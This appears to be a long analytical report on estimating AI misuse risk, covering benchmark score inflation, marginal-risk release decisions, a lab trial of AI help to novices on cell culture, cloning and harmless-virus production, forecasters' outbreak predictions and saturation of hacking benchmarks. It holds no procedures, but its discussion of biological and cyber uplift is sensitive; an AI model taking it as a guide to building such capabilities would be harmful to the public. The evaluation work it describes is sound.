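When models guess right on half the questions they can't answer, their scores rise by only half as much as their true skill. When they guess right three times in four, true skills of 40, 60, 80 and 100 produce scores of 85, 90, 95 and 100. Few tests are that easy to guess, but some models got about half of the WMDP-Bio questions right when shown only the answer options. Part of that may have been real knowledge.

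Other kinds of inflation exaggerate the gain. If leaked solutions double every model's score, a real gain of 10 points looks like 20. Lee and colleagues' hacking results fit this pattern better, because all three models scored a little over twice as high on old puzzles as in live contests. A newer model may also have trained on more leaked answers than an older one, which would also exaggerate the gain. A modeler therefore has to know how a benchmark's scores are inflated before deciding whether the inflation hides marginal risk or overstates it.

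How a developer reports the gain also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing increases in risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Inflation is another reason to avoid percentages. In the example above, the score rises by only 3.5% while the real skill rises by 50%, because the inflated old score is closer to the new score and is also the number the difference is divided by. A modeler also cannot assume that a small gain in score means a small gain in risk, because the curve may be steep near the top.

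CAISI (2026) found a similar contrast when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), in April 2026. The model appeared to be about two months behind the leading American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but it was about eight months behind on CAISI's own set, which included unpublished tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led it by 7 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a public software benchmark, and by 34 points on PortBench, a software test CAISI had kept private. A developer who used the DeepSeek model as a baseline for GPT-5.5 would have seen a much larger improvement on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified.

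We can't attribute the whole contrast to inflation, because the tests also differ in content and difficulty. GPT-5.5 led by an estimated 39 points on hacking puzzles that CAISI took from an existing online platform, so large gaps also appear on tests that aren't secret. SWE-Bench Verified may be too easy to separate these models.

### Marginal reasoning in real decisions

The *Beam Model Technical Report* shows how one company, Reflection, uses marginal risk to decide whether to release an open-weight model. Reflection rated Beam's risk as "Limited" in biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control, which means that Beam does not materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders or add to the threats that comparable open-weight models already pose.

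On a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest among 13 open models and about twice the 31% reference score for human experts. Four of the other models scored 60% or more, so by Reflection's standard Beam added little, although its score might have been alarming if read as an absolute level.

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific or technical education. Half used Beam and half used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and each had five hours to write a plan for recreating a dangerous virus. A specialist graded the plans. The Beam group averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi group 6.6, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero and a single Kimi user earned about 85% of that group's points. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices. The many zeros support this, but the trial could only compare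 the two models. It couldn't measure how much either one helped, because no group worked without AI.

There is no sign that inflated scores for other models influenced Beam's rating. Reflection's 50 hacking challenges were unpublished, so models could not have memorised the solutions, and the trial graded people's plans rather than a model's test answers. But this kind of rating depends on the difference between a new model's scores and those of other models, so errors in the other models' scores matter as much as errors in the new model's own.

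Such errors can lead directly to weaker safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to risk relative to competitors' models. A company might lower its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. It would first have to judge whether the competitor's model had passed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous skill at which added safeguards are due. Williams and colleagues warn that a company could overestimate the competitor's model and use that mistake to justify lowering its own safeguards. Public claims are a poor guide because competitors may exaggerate their results or use tests that are not comparable.

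In that situation the risk estimate for the competitor's model is too high, as the safe-to-ignore argument predicts, but it leads to less caution. OpenAI's framework partly guards against this by requiring the company to rigorously confirm the other model's capability, publicly announce that it is lowering its own safeguards, and keep them stronger than the competitor's. Even if the comparison is accurate, lowering safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both together.

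The errors can also accumulate across releases. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could let total risk grow exponentially, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes how absolute risk can rise unnoticed as the baseline shifts. This can happen even with accurate scores, but inflation can make each step look smaller. Suppose a developer accepts any model that scores no more than 5 points above the best one available. On the test where models guess right three times in four, three successive releases could raise real skill from 40 to 100, and each would pass.

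Early inflation can mislead forecasters in the same way. If the models that scored 85 and 88 came out a year apart, a forecaster who extends the line will expect a perfect score in four years. Real skill, which grew from 40 to 60 in that year, would reach 100 in two years at its current rate. The forecaster overestimates today's skill and underestimates how fast it is growing. Scores seem to plateau because inflation used up most of the scale before the real growth took place. A saturated benchmark can hide growth even when its scores aren't inflated.

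### Several steps, one benchmark

When inflation raises the risk estimate, the final error can be much larger than the error in any one factor, because the cyber risk models multiply the success rates of the steps in an attack. If five rates are each 10% too high, their product is 61% too high (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61).

For the ransomware attack on smaller companies, the five main success rates without AI multiply to 10.9%. If each were a tenth higher, the product would be 17.6%, and the estimated yearly damage would rise from $102 million to about $164 million. If all ten factors that the experts estimated from benchmark results were 10% too high and all entered the formula as multipliers, the damage estimate would be 2.6 times as high as it should be, or about $265 million instead of $102 million.

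Errors from unrelated sources would partly cancel. If three rates were 10% too high and two were 10% too low, their product would be only about 8% too high. But every factor that the experts estimated depends on one of just two benchmarks, so inflation tends to move many of them in the same direction. Murray and colleagues consider the shared benchmarks useful because they help capture how success at one step is related to success at another. That is reasonable when the score reflects real skill, but an inflated score introduces the same error into the estimates for steps throughout the attack.

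The ranges around the final estimate do not include this error. The experts' ranges reflect their uncertainty about how much a given skill would help an attacker, not about whether the AI model has that skill. The method can also use a range of possible skill levels as input, but Murray and colleagues entered a single level on each benchmark for the best AI models of 2025.

The errors can grow only so far, because no success rate can exceed 100%. If a step already works 95% of the time, the estimate of its success rate cannot be 10% too high. For a related reason, Murray and colleagues did not ask the experts about steps with a baseline of 85% or more. The harder steps, where AI could help most, leave more room for error.

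Multiplying the success rates also compounds any unnecessary discount. If the experts have already allowed for inflation and the modeler takes another 10% off each of five success rates, the product falls by 41%. With 20% off each, it falls to about a third of its proper value.

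## How accurate were risk forecasts made when biology scores were high?

Large outbreaks are too rare for anyone to check a forecast of one within a few years. But a group of experts and forecasters also predicted how many beginners would complete the main laboratory steps for building a virus, with and without AI, and researchers could soon measure that. When the group made its predictions, AI models had begun to outscore specialists on biology tests.

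The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is a set of hard questions about practical problems in virology experiments. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better on it than 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. Until then, as METR points out, developers could treat below-expert scores as evidence that a model posed little risk. Once models outscored the experts, developers could no longer use the tests this way, but the high scores didn't show that a beginner could use the models to make a virus.

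### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the trial and recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

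Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions, so they had to find out for themselves which methods and materials to use. The trial had three core tasks:

- Cell culture: keep human cells alive and growing through three transfers to fresh containers.
- Molecular cloning: join pieces of DNA into two plasmids (small rings of DNA) without a single error.
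- Virus production: use human cells to make a harmless virus.

Five of the 76 people without AI (6.6%) and four of the 77 with AI (5.2%) completed all three tasks. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that with numbers this small, one or two lucky participants can swing the result.

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had estimated the success rates in order to decide how many people to recruit. Their estimates were far from the results:

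| Task | Expected without AI | Expected with AI | Actual without AI | Actual with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

They had expected AI to help most with cloning and least with cell culture, but the opposite happened. This is surprising because much of cloning involves reading DNA sequences and choosing fragments, which a model can do on a computer, while cell culture depends on manual skill and visual judgment. Hong and colleagues had also chosen the models partly for their scores on cloning questions. In the trial, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) later concluded in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that such mistakes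 may partly explain the disappointing result.

The best evidence that AI helped comes from cell culture, where 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the success rates were 80% with AI and 62.5% without it, a gap that would arise by chance 2.5% of the time. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without requiring stronger evidence for each one, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance.

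The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, such as requesting the correct materials, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks (the three core ones, a pipetting exercise and a measurement of RNA) in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies a beginner's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, and the estimated probability that AI helps at all is 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32.

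The trial's main weakness is that so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not have a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one.

The completion rates also show how a risk model that multiplies the success rates of individual steps can go wrong. Multiplying the three tasks' success rates gives 1.2% without AI and 1.9% with it, which suggests that AI raises success by about 60%. The actual completion rates were several times higher, and the AI group's was lower than the other group's. That difference between the groups may be due to chance, but the higher rates make sense because people who succeed at one task are more likely to succeed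 at the next, and participants had to pass cell culture before they could try virus production. Murray and colleagues' formula for cyberattacks avoids this error only if the experts estimate each step's chance of success given success at the one before, rather than judging how hard each step is on its own.

### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. The group included 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The table shows the median forecasts for completing all three core tasks, and the last two columns compare the two medians in each row.

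| | Without AI | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 points | 2.3 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 points | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 points | 2.0 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. At a success rate of 27%, about 21 people in the AI group would have completed the tasks, but only four did.

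Part of this error came from overrating beginners, because the forecasters also expected nearly twice as many successes without AI as there were. No benchmark score can explain that part. If they had known the true rate without AI and still expected AI to multiply it by 2.3, they would have predicted about 15% for the AI group instead of 27%, so overrating beginners would account for more than half of the 22-point error. If they had instead still expected AI to add 15 points, they would have predicted about 22%, and overrating beginners would account for only a quarter. The split depends on whether forecasters expect AI to multiply the success rate or add to it, which we can't tell from the survey.

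The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mostly because they expected 30% of beginners to succeed without any AI. Perhaps people who have done such work for years forget how hard it was to learn. They expected a modest benefit from AI. Their medians imply a ratio of 1.3, close to Hong and colleagues' later estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks. Their large error therefore doesn't show that high test scores led them to overestimate AI's benefit. The differences between the groups are uncertain, though, because there were only 17 virologists.

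The trial is also much stronger evidence against the expected difference than against the expected ratio. Its 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which rules out the 15 points that the median forecasts implied. The interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the expected ratio of 2.3 remains possible. We can be confident that forecasters overestimated how many beginners would succeed with AI, but less confident that they overestimated how much AI multiplies the chance of success. The second judgement is the one that matters when a modeler multiplies a reliable baseline by an expert's ratio.

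It is also hard to say how much the test scores contributed to the error, because nobody ran the same survey with forecasters who thought the models had scored badly. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments in social science experiments, so some of the optimism about AI might have existed without the high scores. There is also no evidence that the VCT score was inflated. A construct gap would produce the same overestimate, because answering a virologist's question is a different skill from guiding a beginner through eight weeks of laboratory work. Still, one of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, concludes that the risk in mid-2025 was lower than most experts had inferred from benchmark results alone.

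### Why the estimates of outbreak risk fell so little

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely a large human-caused outbreak was in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate. They counted an outbreak as large if it caused at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and another quarter said 1% or more.

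Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

The forecasters' estimate of outbreak risk fell by only a third, which looks like a weak response given that they had expected about five times as many successes in the AI group as there were.

Much of the explanation is probably that the question covers far more than the trial did. An outbreak could start with an accident at a professional laboratory, a state weapons programme or a trained biologist acting alone, and none of these depends on whether beginners can follow a chatbot's advice. Suppose a share s of the risk comes from beginners with AI, and a forecaster cuts only that share, in line with the trial result:

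new estimate = 0.3% × (1 − s + s × 5.2/27)

If s is 10%, the estimate falls only to 0.28%. It falls to 0.2% if s is about 41%. By this measure, the forecasters' response was fairly strong, unless they had attributed a very large part of the danger to AI-assisted beginners. However, the median hides a lot of variation, since nearly half of the forecasters did not change their estimates.

Another possible reason is that the trial used models from 2025 and the question was about 2028, when better models might help more. The forecasters' other answers make this less convincing. After seeing the results, they expected 7% of the AI group to succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their new forecast for beginners using 2030 AI was therefore much lower than their original forecast for beginners using 2025 AI. If outbreak risk depended mainly on such beginners, the forecasters'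 risk estimates should have fallen further.

The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately gave a median estimate of outbreak risk of 0.18% before the results and 0.10% afterwards. Their initial estimate was somewhat lower than the others', but the gap was small compared with the spread of opinion. Two people could agree about how well beginners would do in a laboratory and still differ a hundredfold on the risk of an outbreak. Even when the forecasters imagined a future trial in which AI made success five times as likely, their median estimate of outbreak risk only about doubled.

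We can't attribute the whole fall to the trial either, because the forecasters also saw one another's forecasts before answering again. Their estimates moved closer together, so some of them may have been responding to their colleagues.

Nobody can say whether 0.2% is more accurate than 0.3%, because we should expect a year without a large outbreak in either case. By the forecasters' own later judgement in the second survey, their first estimate was about one and a half times too high. This error is much smaller than their error about the trial because they were estimating the total risk from all sources. A risk model for a single scenario includes no other sources, so if it multiplied by a rate of beginners' success that was five times too high, its estimate of harm would also be five times too high.

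### Larger gains on a screen

Beginners gain far more from AI when they only have to answer questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners difficult problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, typically completed one computer task each, either with or without AI. The models were mostly from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so progress in AI can't explain the difference in results.

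Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They describe the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer and is therefore somewhat larger than a ratio of percentages. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. On the VCT, beginners scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Beginners with AI outscored the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores.

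A modeler who took 4.16 as the uplift for a laboratory task would have used a figure about three times as high as Hong and colleagues' estimate of 1.42. Both numbers are uncertain because the samples were small, and they measure different things, but we should expect a difference like this from a construct gap. The 4.16 comes from a study in which the model's answer was the finished product, while the beginners in Hong and colleagues' study had to understand the model's advice, check it and carry it out by hand.

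Inflation could also affect the on-screen result. The models often scored higher alone than the people using them. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and beginners with AI scored 42.2%. If a model has memorised an answer, its user can copy it, and this can also inflate the uplift measured in a trial that uses the benchmark. A few participants noticed that some questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a general test, were posted online in full, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on the general test early. They had also used private tests, and nothing suggests that leaked answers explain most of the gain.

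On one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design problem, AI did not help. Participants scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the paper the problem was based on, and they suspect this removed much of AI's advantage because nobody had to search for the key information. Some models also refused to help, and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

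Models often outperform their own users, which supports the objection that beginners in the Active Site trial used the models badly. In that trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, although a photograph of the cells might have helped with cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An attacker who was better at using AI might therefore gain more than these participants did.

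There is weak evidence against this objection. People in the AI group who used the models more, or who uploaded more pictures, did not do significantly better at cell culture. But the amount of use is a poor measure of skill, because people who are struggling may ask more questions. The four-hour introduction to AI models before the trial may also have been too short to teach people much. For such reasons, Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

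An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico used a task that was too easy, the opposite of Active Site's problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five used the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five used the internet alone. Three of the five with AI completed the three-day procedure on their first attempt, as did one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in the AI group's favour would still occur by chance about one time in four.

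After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without. A chemical test then confirmed the protein in three samples from the AI group and two from the other. The researchers had let an expert help anyone who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. We can't tell from these numbers how much AI helps, but the researchers observed a possible reason why a high test score may not carry over to a laboratory. While they were preparing the study, an earlier version of the AI system, which could see and speak, kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that didn't have one, an error that a written exam would not reveal.

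### Would trained biologists gain more?

Even a perfect trial with beginners would leave out the people who may matter most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer. They also have fewer gaps in their knowledge, so a biologist who already knows how to grow cells might need help only with choosing DNA fragments, and one good answer could be enough.

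Active Site's trial can't show how much AI would help a trained researcher, because all the participants were close to beginners. Prior experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped them with cell culture, but their range of experience was narrow. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial that compares experienced biologists with and without AI. According to METR, such trials would be harder to run because experts are harder to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at a standard procedure.

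The argument for studying beginners is that they far outnumber trained people, so if the wish to cause mass harm is equally rare in both groups, most of the people who have it will be untrained. But a trained person is much more likely to succeed, and AI could raise the risk from trained people without a trial with beginners showing it. A modeler needs separate estimates for the two groups, because one average uplift for all attackers would hide the difference.

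Lack of laboratory experience may also be a smaller obstacle than the completion rates suggest. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest ways to misuse biology require only basic skills. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting and sterile work in days with supervision, or in weeks without it. Learning to carry out a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to deal with failures that no manual describes takes years.

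Active Site's participants had 156 hours in total, or about four weeks of full-time work, to learn several techniques without a teacher. Their low success rate is roughly what we would expect from those estimates, and a determined person could keep practising for much longer. But the trial also made some things easier than they would be in reality. It supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning and let people attempt the tasks separately. Because the limited time and the easier conditions have opposite effects, we can't say whether the trial overstates or understates what a real attacker could do.

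### Trials with newer models

All of these results come from models more than a year old. No one appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models, although Active Site says it plans to repeat its method. Reflection's comparison of Beam and Kimi K3 used newer models but involved no laboratory work.

Cloning is still difficult for AI, and it is where participants fell furthest short of the researchers' expectations. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tests whether a model can produce a complete plan for a cloning experiment. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 30.6% overall. On the 50 tasks that required a full procedure, it succeeded 27% of the time, and even with ten tries it left 14 of them unsolved. Losing track of a constraint partway through was a more common problem than lacking basic knowledge, which was rare. For example, the model chose two pieces of DNA that could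 not work together under the conditions it had specified. An experienced biologist would routinely check for such mistakes, but a beginner might not notice them and would have trouble picking out the one good plan among ten.

It would therefore be a mistake to assume either that 2026 models have removed the obstacles or that the 2025 result still holds. The old forecasts were about five times too high, but the forecasters have already made most of that correction by lowering their prediction for the AI group from 27% in 2025 to 7% for a repeat in 2026. Also dividing the new forecast by five would give 1.4%, well below the 6.6% that beginners achieved without any AI.

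## Can a dangerous skill grow unseen when a benchmark is full or distrusted?

A modeler who applies the 2025 laboratory result to every new model assumes that new models help beginners as little as the old ones did. If the new ones help more, the old discount hides the improvement. A saturated benchmark can also hide it, because stronger models can't score above full marks. An estimate based on that score then stops rising while the skill continues to grow.

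### How long a discount stays valid

Findings about AI models go out of date quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 language models released between July 2024 and September 2026. By the end of that period, 44% of the effects had largely vanished (a fifth or less of the original effect remained), 34% had weakened, 16% persisted and 6% had become stronger. For example, 55% of the sources that ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews in 2023 were fake, but recent models given the same prompts rarely invent sources.

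Most of the findings that no longer hold were failures that newer models don't make. Findings about lesser-known weaknesses may go out of date less often, because developers have the most reason to fix the widely cited ones. The experiments also tested only what models write, and results from trials of hands-on work may go out of date at a different rate. A risk modeler needs to know why the beginners failed to judge whether the 2025 laboratory result still applies.

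### Wrong plans and failed experiments

In Active Site's trial, beginners with AI did no better overall than beginners with only the internet. To find out why, Rodriguez and colleagues, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, read the participants' conversations with the models and checked their laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on a part of the cloning task that requires no manual skill. Participants had to work out which two of 17 DNA fragments would fit together to make each plasmid, and by which method. A model that has the sequences should be able to answer this.

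In the AI group, 60 people requested materials, and Hong and colleagues counted 56 of them as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 made the correct plasmids, so it looked as if nearly everyone had a good plan and most of them failed in the lab. But many of the 56 had asked for several fragments, only some of which were right. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore counted what each person used in their last attempt.

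| Outcome for the 77 people with AI | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requested no materials | 17 | 22% |
| Used the wrong fragments | 27 | 35% |
| Used the right fragments and the wrong method | 4 | 5% |
| Had a workable plan but failed in the laboratory | 17 | 22% |
| Made the correct plasmids | 12 | 16% |

More than half of the 60 people who requested materials ended up with a plan that could not have worked, however good their technique. Of the 29 with a workable plan, 41% succeeded, compared with the 21% implied by the original count of 56.

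In the conversations, the mid-2025 models frequently gave wrong advice and handled poorly written questions badly. Some of the 31 unworkable plans may still have been the participants' fault, since a beginner can misread or ignore good advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle poorly written questions much better. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. They compared only the advice, because no beginners used the newer models' advice in a laboratory.

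By a rough estimate, better advice might at most have doubled the cloning success rate. Suppose all 31 people with unworkable plans had received a workable one. If none of them had the manual skill to carry it out, the group's success rate would have stayed at 16%. If they had done as well as the other 29, about 13 more people would have succeeded, and the rate would have been 32%. That second figure is probably too high, because people who chose the right fragments were probably also more careful at the bench. Even 32% is far below the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues had expected.

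The 2025 result is evidence about mid-2025 models. Applying the full discount to a 2026 model assumes that beginners using it would still start laboratory work with the wrong DNA. Removing the discount entirely would go too far, because GPT-6 Astra still failed on most of the full cloning procedures in *BenchBench-Cloning*. Choosing from 17 fragments is a much smaller problem than writing a complete plan, so a model can solve the first and still struggle with the second.

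### Is lack of practice a lasting barrier?

The 17 people who failed with a workable plan needed more than better advice. Many researchers attribute such failures to a lack of tacit knowledge. Jia and colleagues, also at SecureBio, define this as skills and insights that people have but find difficult to write down or teach. If AI models can't pass on this knowledge, a risk modeler could apply the same discount to all of them, however good their answers are.

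Jia and colleagues argue that this barrier is weak. They say people use one term for everything from handling a pipette to an expert's sense of why an experiment went wrong, which makes all of these skills look as hard to acquire as the hardest one. Some of this knowledge is muscle memory, some belongs to a team rather than a person, and some is advice that experts could write down but usually don't. Jia and colleagues think risk estimates should focus more on how long each skill takes to learn and whether a dangerous project needs it. They consider the barrier low by that measure, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic skills.

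They point out that many people have those basic skills. About 131,500 people earned biology degrees in the United States in 2022, and about 7,500 students, some in high school, take part each year in iGEM, a genetic engineering competition. Amateurs work in community laboratories, and teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. Training material is easy to find, and many procedures still work despite some mistakes.

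The best reply is that most of these people had help. A biology student has a supervisor who notices mistakes, equipment that somebody else maintains, and classmates to ask. An attacker working in secret has none of this. The degree figures show that many people can learn laboratory work when someone teaches them, but not that they can learn it alone. In Active Site's trial, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed even though they had a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks.

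That reply justifies a lower estimate for a lone beginner with limited time, but not a permanent reduction, because AI may also help with the manual work. Active Site reports signs that the models helped participants with tasks involving tacit knowledge and that people with AI needed fewer attempts. The clearest gain was in cell culture, a hands-on task where we would expect the least benefit if AI couldn't help with tacit knowledge at all.

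Newer models may also be better at working out what went wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks that require a model to interpret raw experimental data. Everyday laboratory results include failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and a beginner with a dying cell culture would have to interpret the same kind of evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in places. A modeler who attributes part of the 2025 result to inexperience should expect that part to shrink too, though probably more slowly than the planning errors.

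### Cybench reaches full marks

Murray and colleagues wanted unsaturated benchmarks for their cyber risk models, so that the models would also cover skills no AI had yet shown. Cybench was still unsaturated in 2025. GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of its tasks in 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% in early 2025. They used a score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did best on Cybench among the AI models they considered. TakeoverBench, a website that tracks such results, lists the same score.

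Anthropic's system cards, which describe the company's tests of each model, show how quickly scores approached the benchmark's maximum. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives average success rates on a single try of 60% for Sonnet 4.5, 79% for Opus 4.5 and 93% for Opus 4.6. The difference between 55% and 60% for Sonnet 4.5 is about two tasks.

Which model first reached 100% depends on the measure. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least once in 30 tries on every task that Anthropic ran. This is a lenient standard, because a model that solves a task on only one try in ten would meet it 96% of the time. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task on all ten of its tries. That is 100% by the stricter single-try measure, and it also meets the standard in Murray and colleagues' mapping, which is success more than nine times in ten. Anthropic ran only 35 of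 the 40 tasks because of technical constraints.

Opus 4.6 may have reached 100% on single tries as well. Anthropic found that its graders had marked some successful answers as failures, so some older scores were too low. This error, the opposite of score inflation, went unnoticed until the benchmark was nearly full.

Anthropic called Cybench saturated in February. In April it wrote that the benchmark was "no longer sufficiently informative" about what leading models can do, and that it was considering whether to keep reporting results from hacking puzzles. That was only four months after Murray and colleagues published their risk models.

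The pilot mapping of Murray and colleagues now gives a leading model the top value, a 40–65% chance that the gang succeeds with its malware. The experts gave those estimates for a model that could solve the hardest puzzle they saw and nothing harder. A much more capable model gets the same 40–65%, which is at best a minimum for that model.

The five missing tasks make little difference to this problem. If a modeler counted them as failures, as Murray and colleagues did for Sonnet 4.5, Mythos Preview would stop at the 35th task, one rank below the hardest puzzle in the pilot. Its estimate would be somewhat lower, but the next model to get full marks on the same 35 tasks would receive the same estimate.

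In the later risk models, only some factors have reached their maximum. In the scenario of ransomware against smaller companies, five of the ten factors that experts estimated depend on Cybench and can't rise any further. The other five depend on BountyBench and can still rise if somebody tests newer models on it. Comparing the two groups over time would then be misleading, because AI's help with some steps of an attack would seem to have stopped increasing only because Cybench could no longer measure the increase.

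Models still score very differently on harder tests. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, gives a model credit only if it completes a whole task. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) lists the scores below. The last column assumes that all three models would get full marks on Cybench, which seems a safe assumption for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 because both came out after Opus 4.6.

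| Model | CyScenarioBench | Pilot mapping, from Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% | 40–65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% | 40–65% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | 40–65% |

Mythos 5 completes more than twice as many of these tasks as Opus 4.8, but the mapping gives both models the same estimate. Differences of this size matter in practice. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 5 less capable at hacking than Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and judged both Opus models much less capable than Mythos 5. It gave Sonnet 5 safeguards similar to those of the Opus models.

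Discounting scores for inflation can lower the ceiling further. Lee and colleagues found that models in 2025 scored about 2.3 times as high on old puzzles as in live contests. A modeler who divided Mythos Preview's score by 2.3 would get 43%, less than the uncorrected 55% that Murray and colleagues used for Sonnet 4.5. No later model could get more than 43% after the same discount, because none can score above 100%. But the ratio has to shrink as models improve, because a model that solved half the puzzles in live contests would need to score 115% on the old ones to maintain it.

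### The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

A full benchmark has already misled people about a real difference between models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it described a large improvement in hacking skill and restricted access to the model. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and had been released without catastrophe.

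Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found two reasons for the apparent tie. Some of the tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 in ability, while the version Anthropic's partners received in April was much stronger. Scores on many of the benchmarks were also already near the maximum, so the stronger version had little room to score higher.

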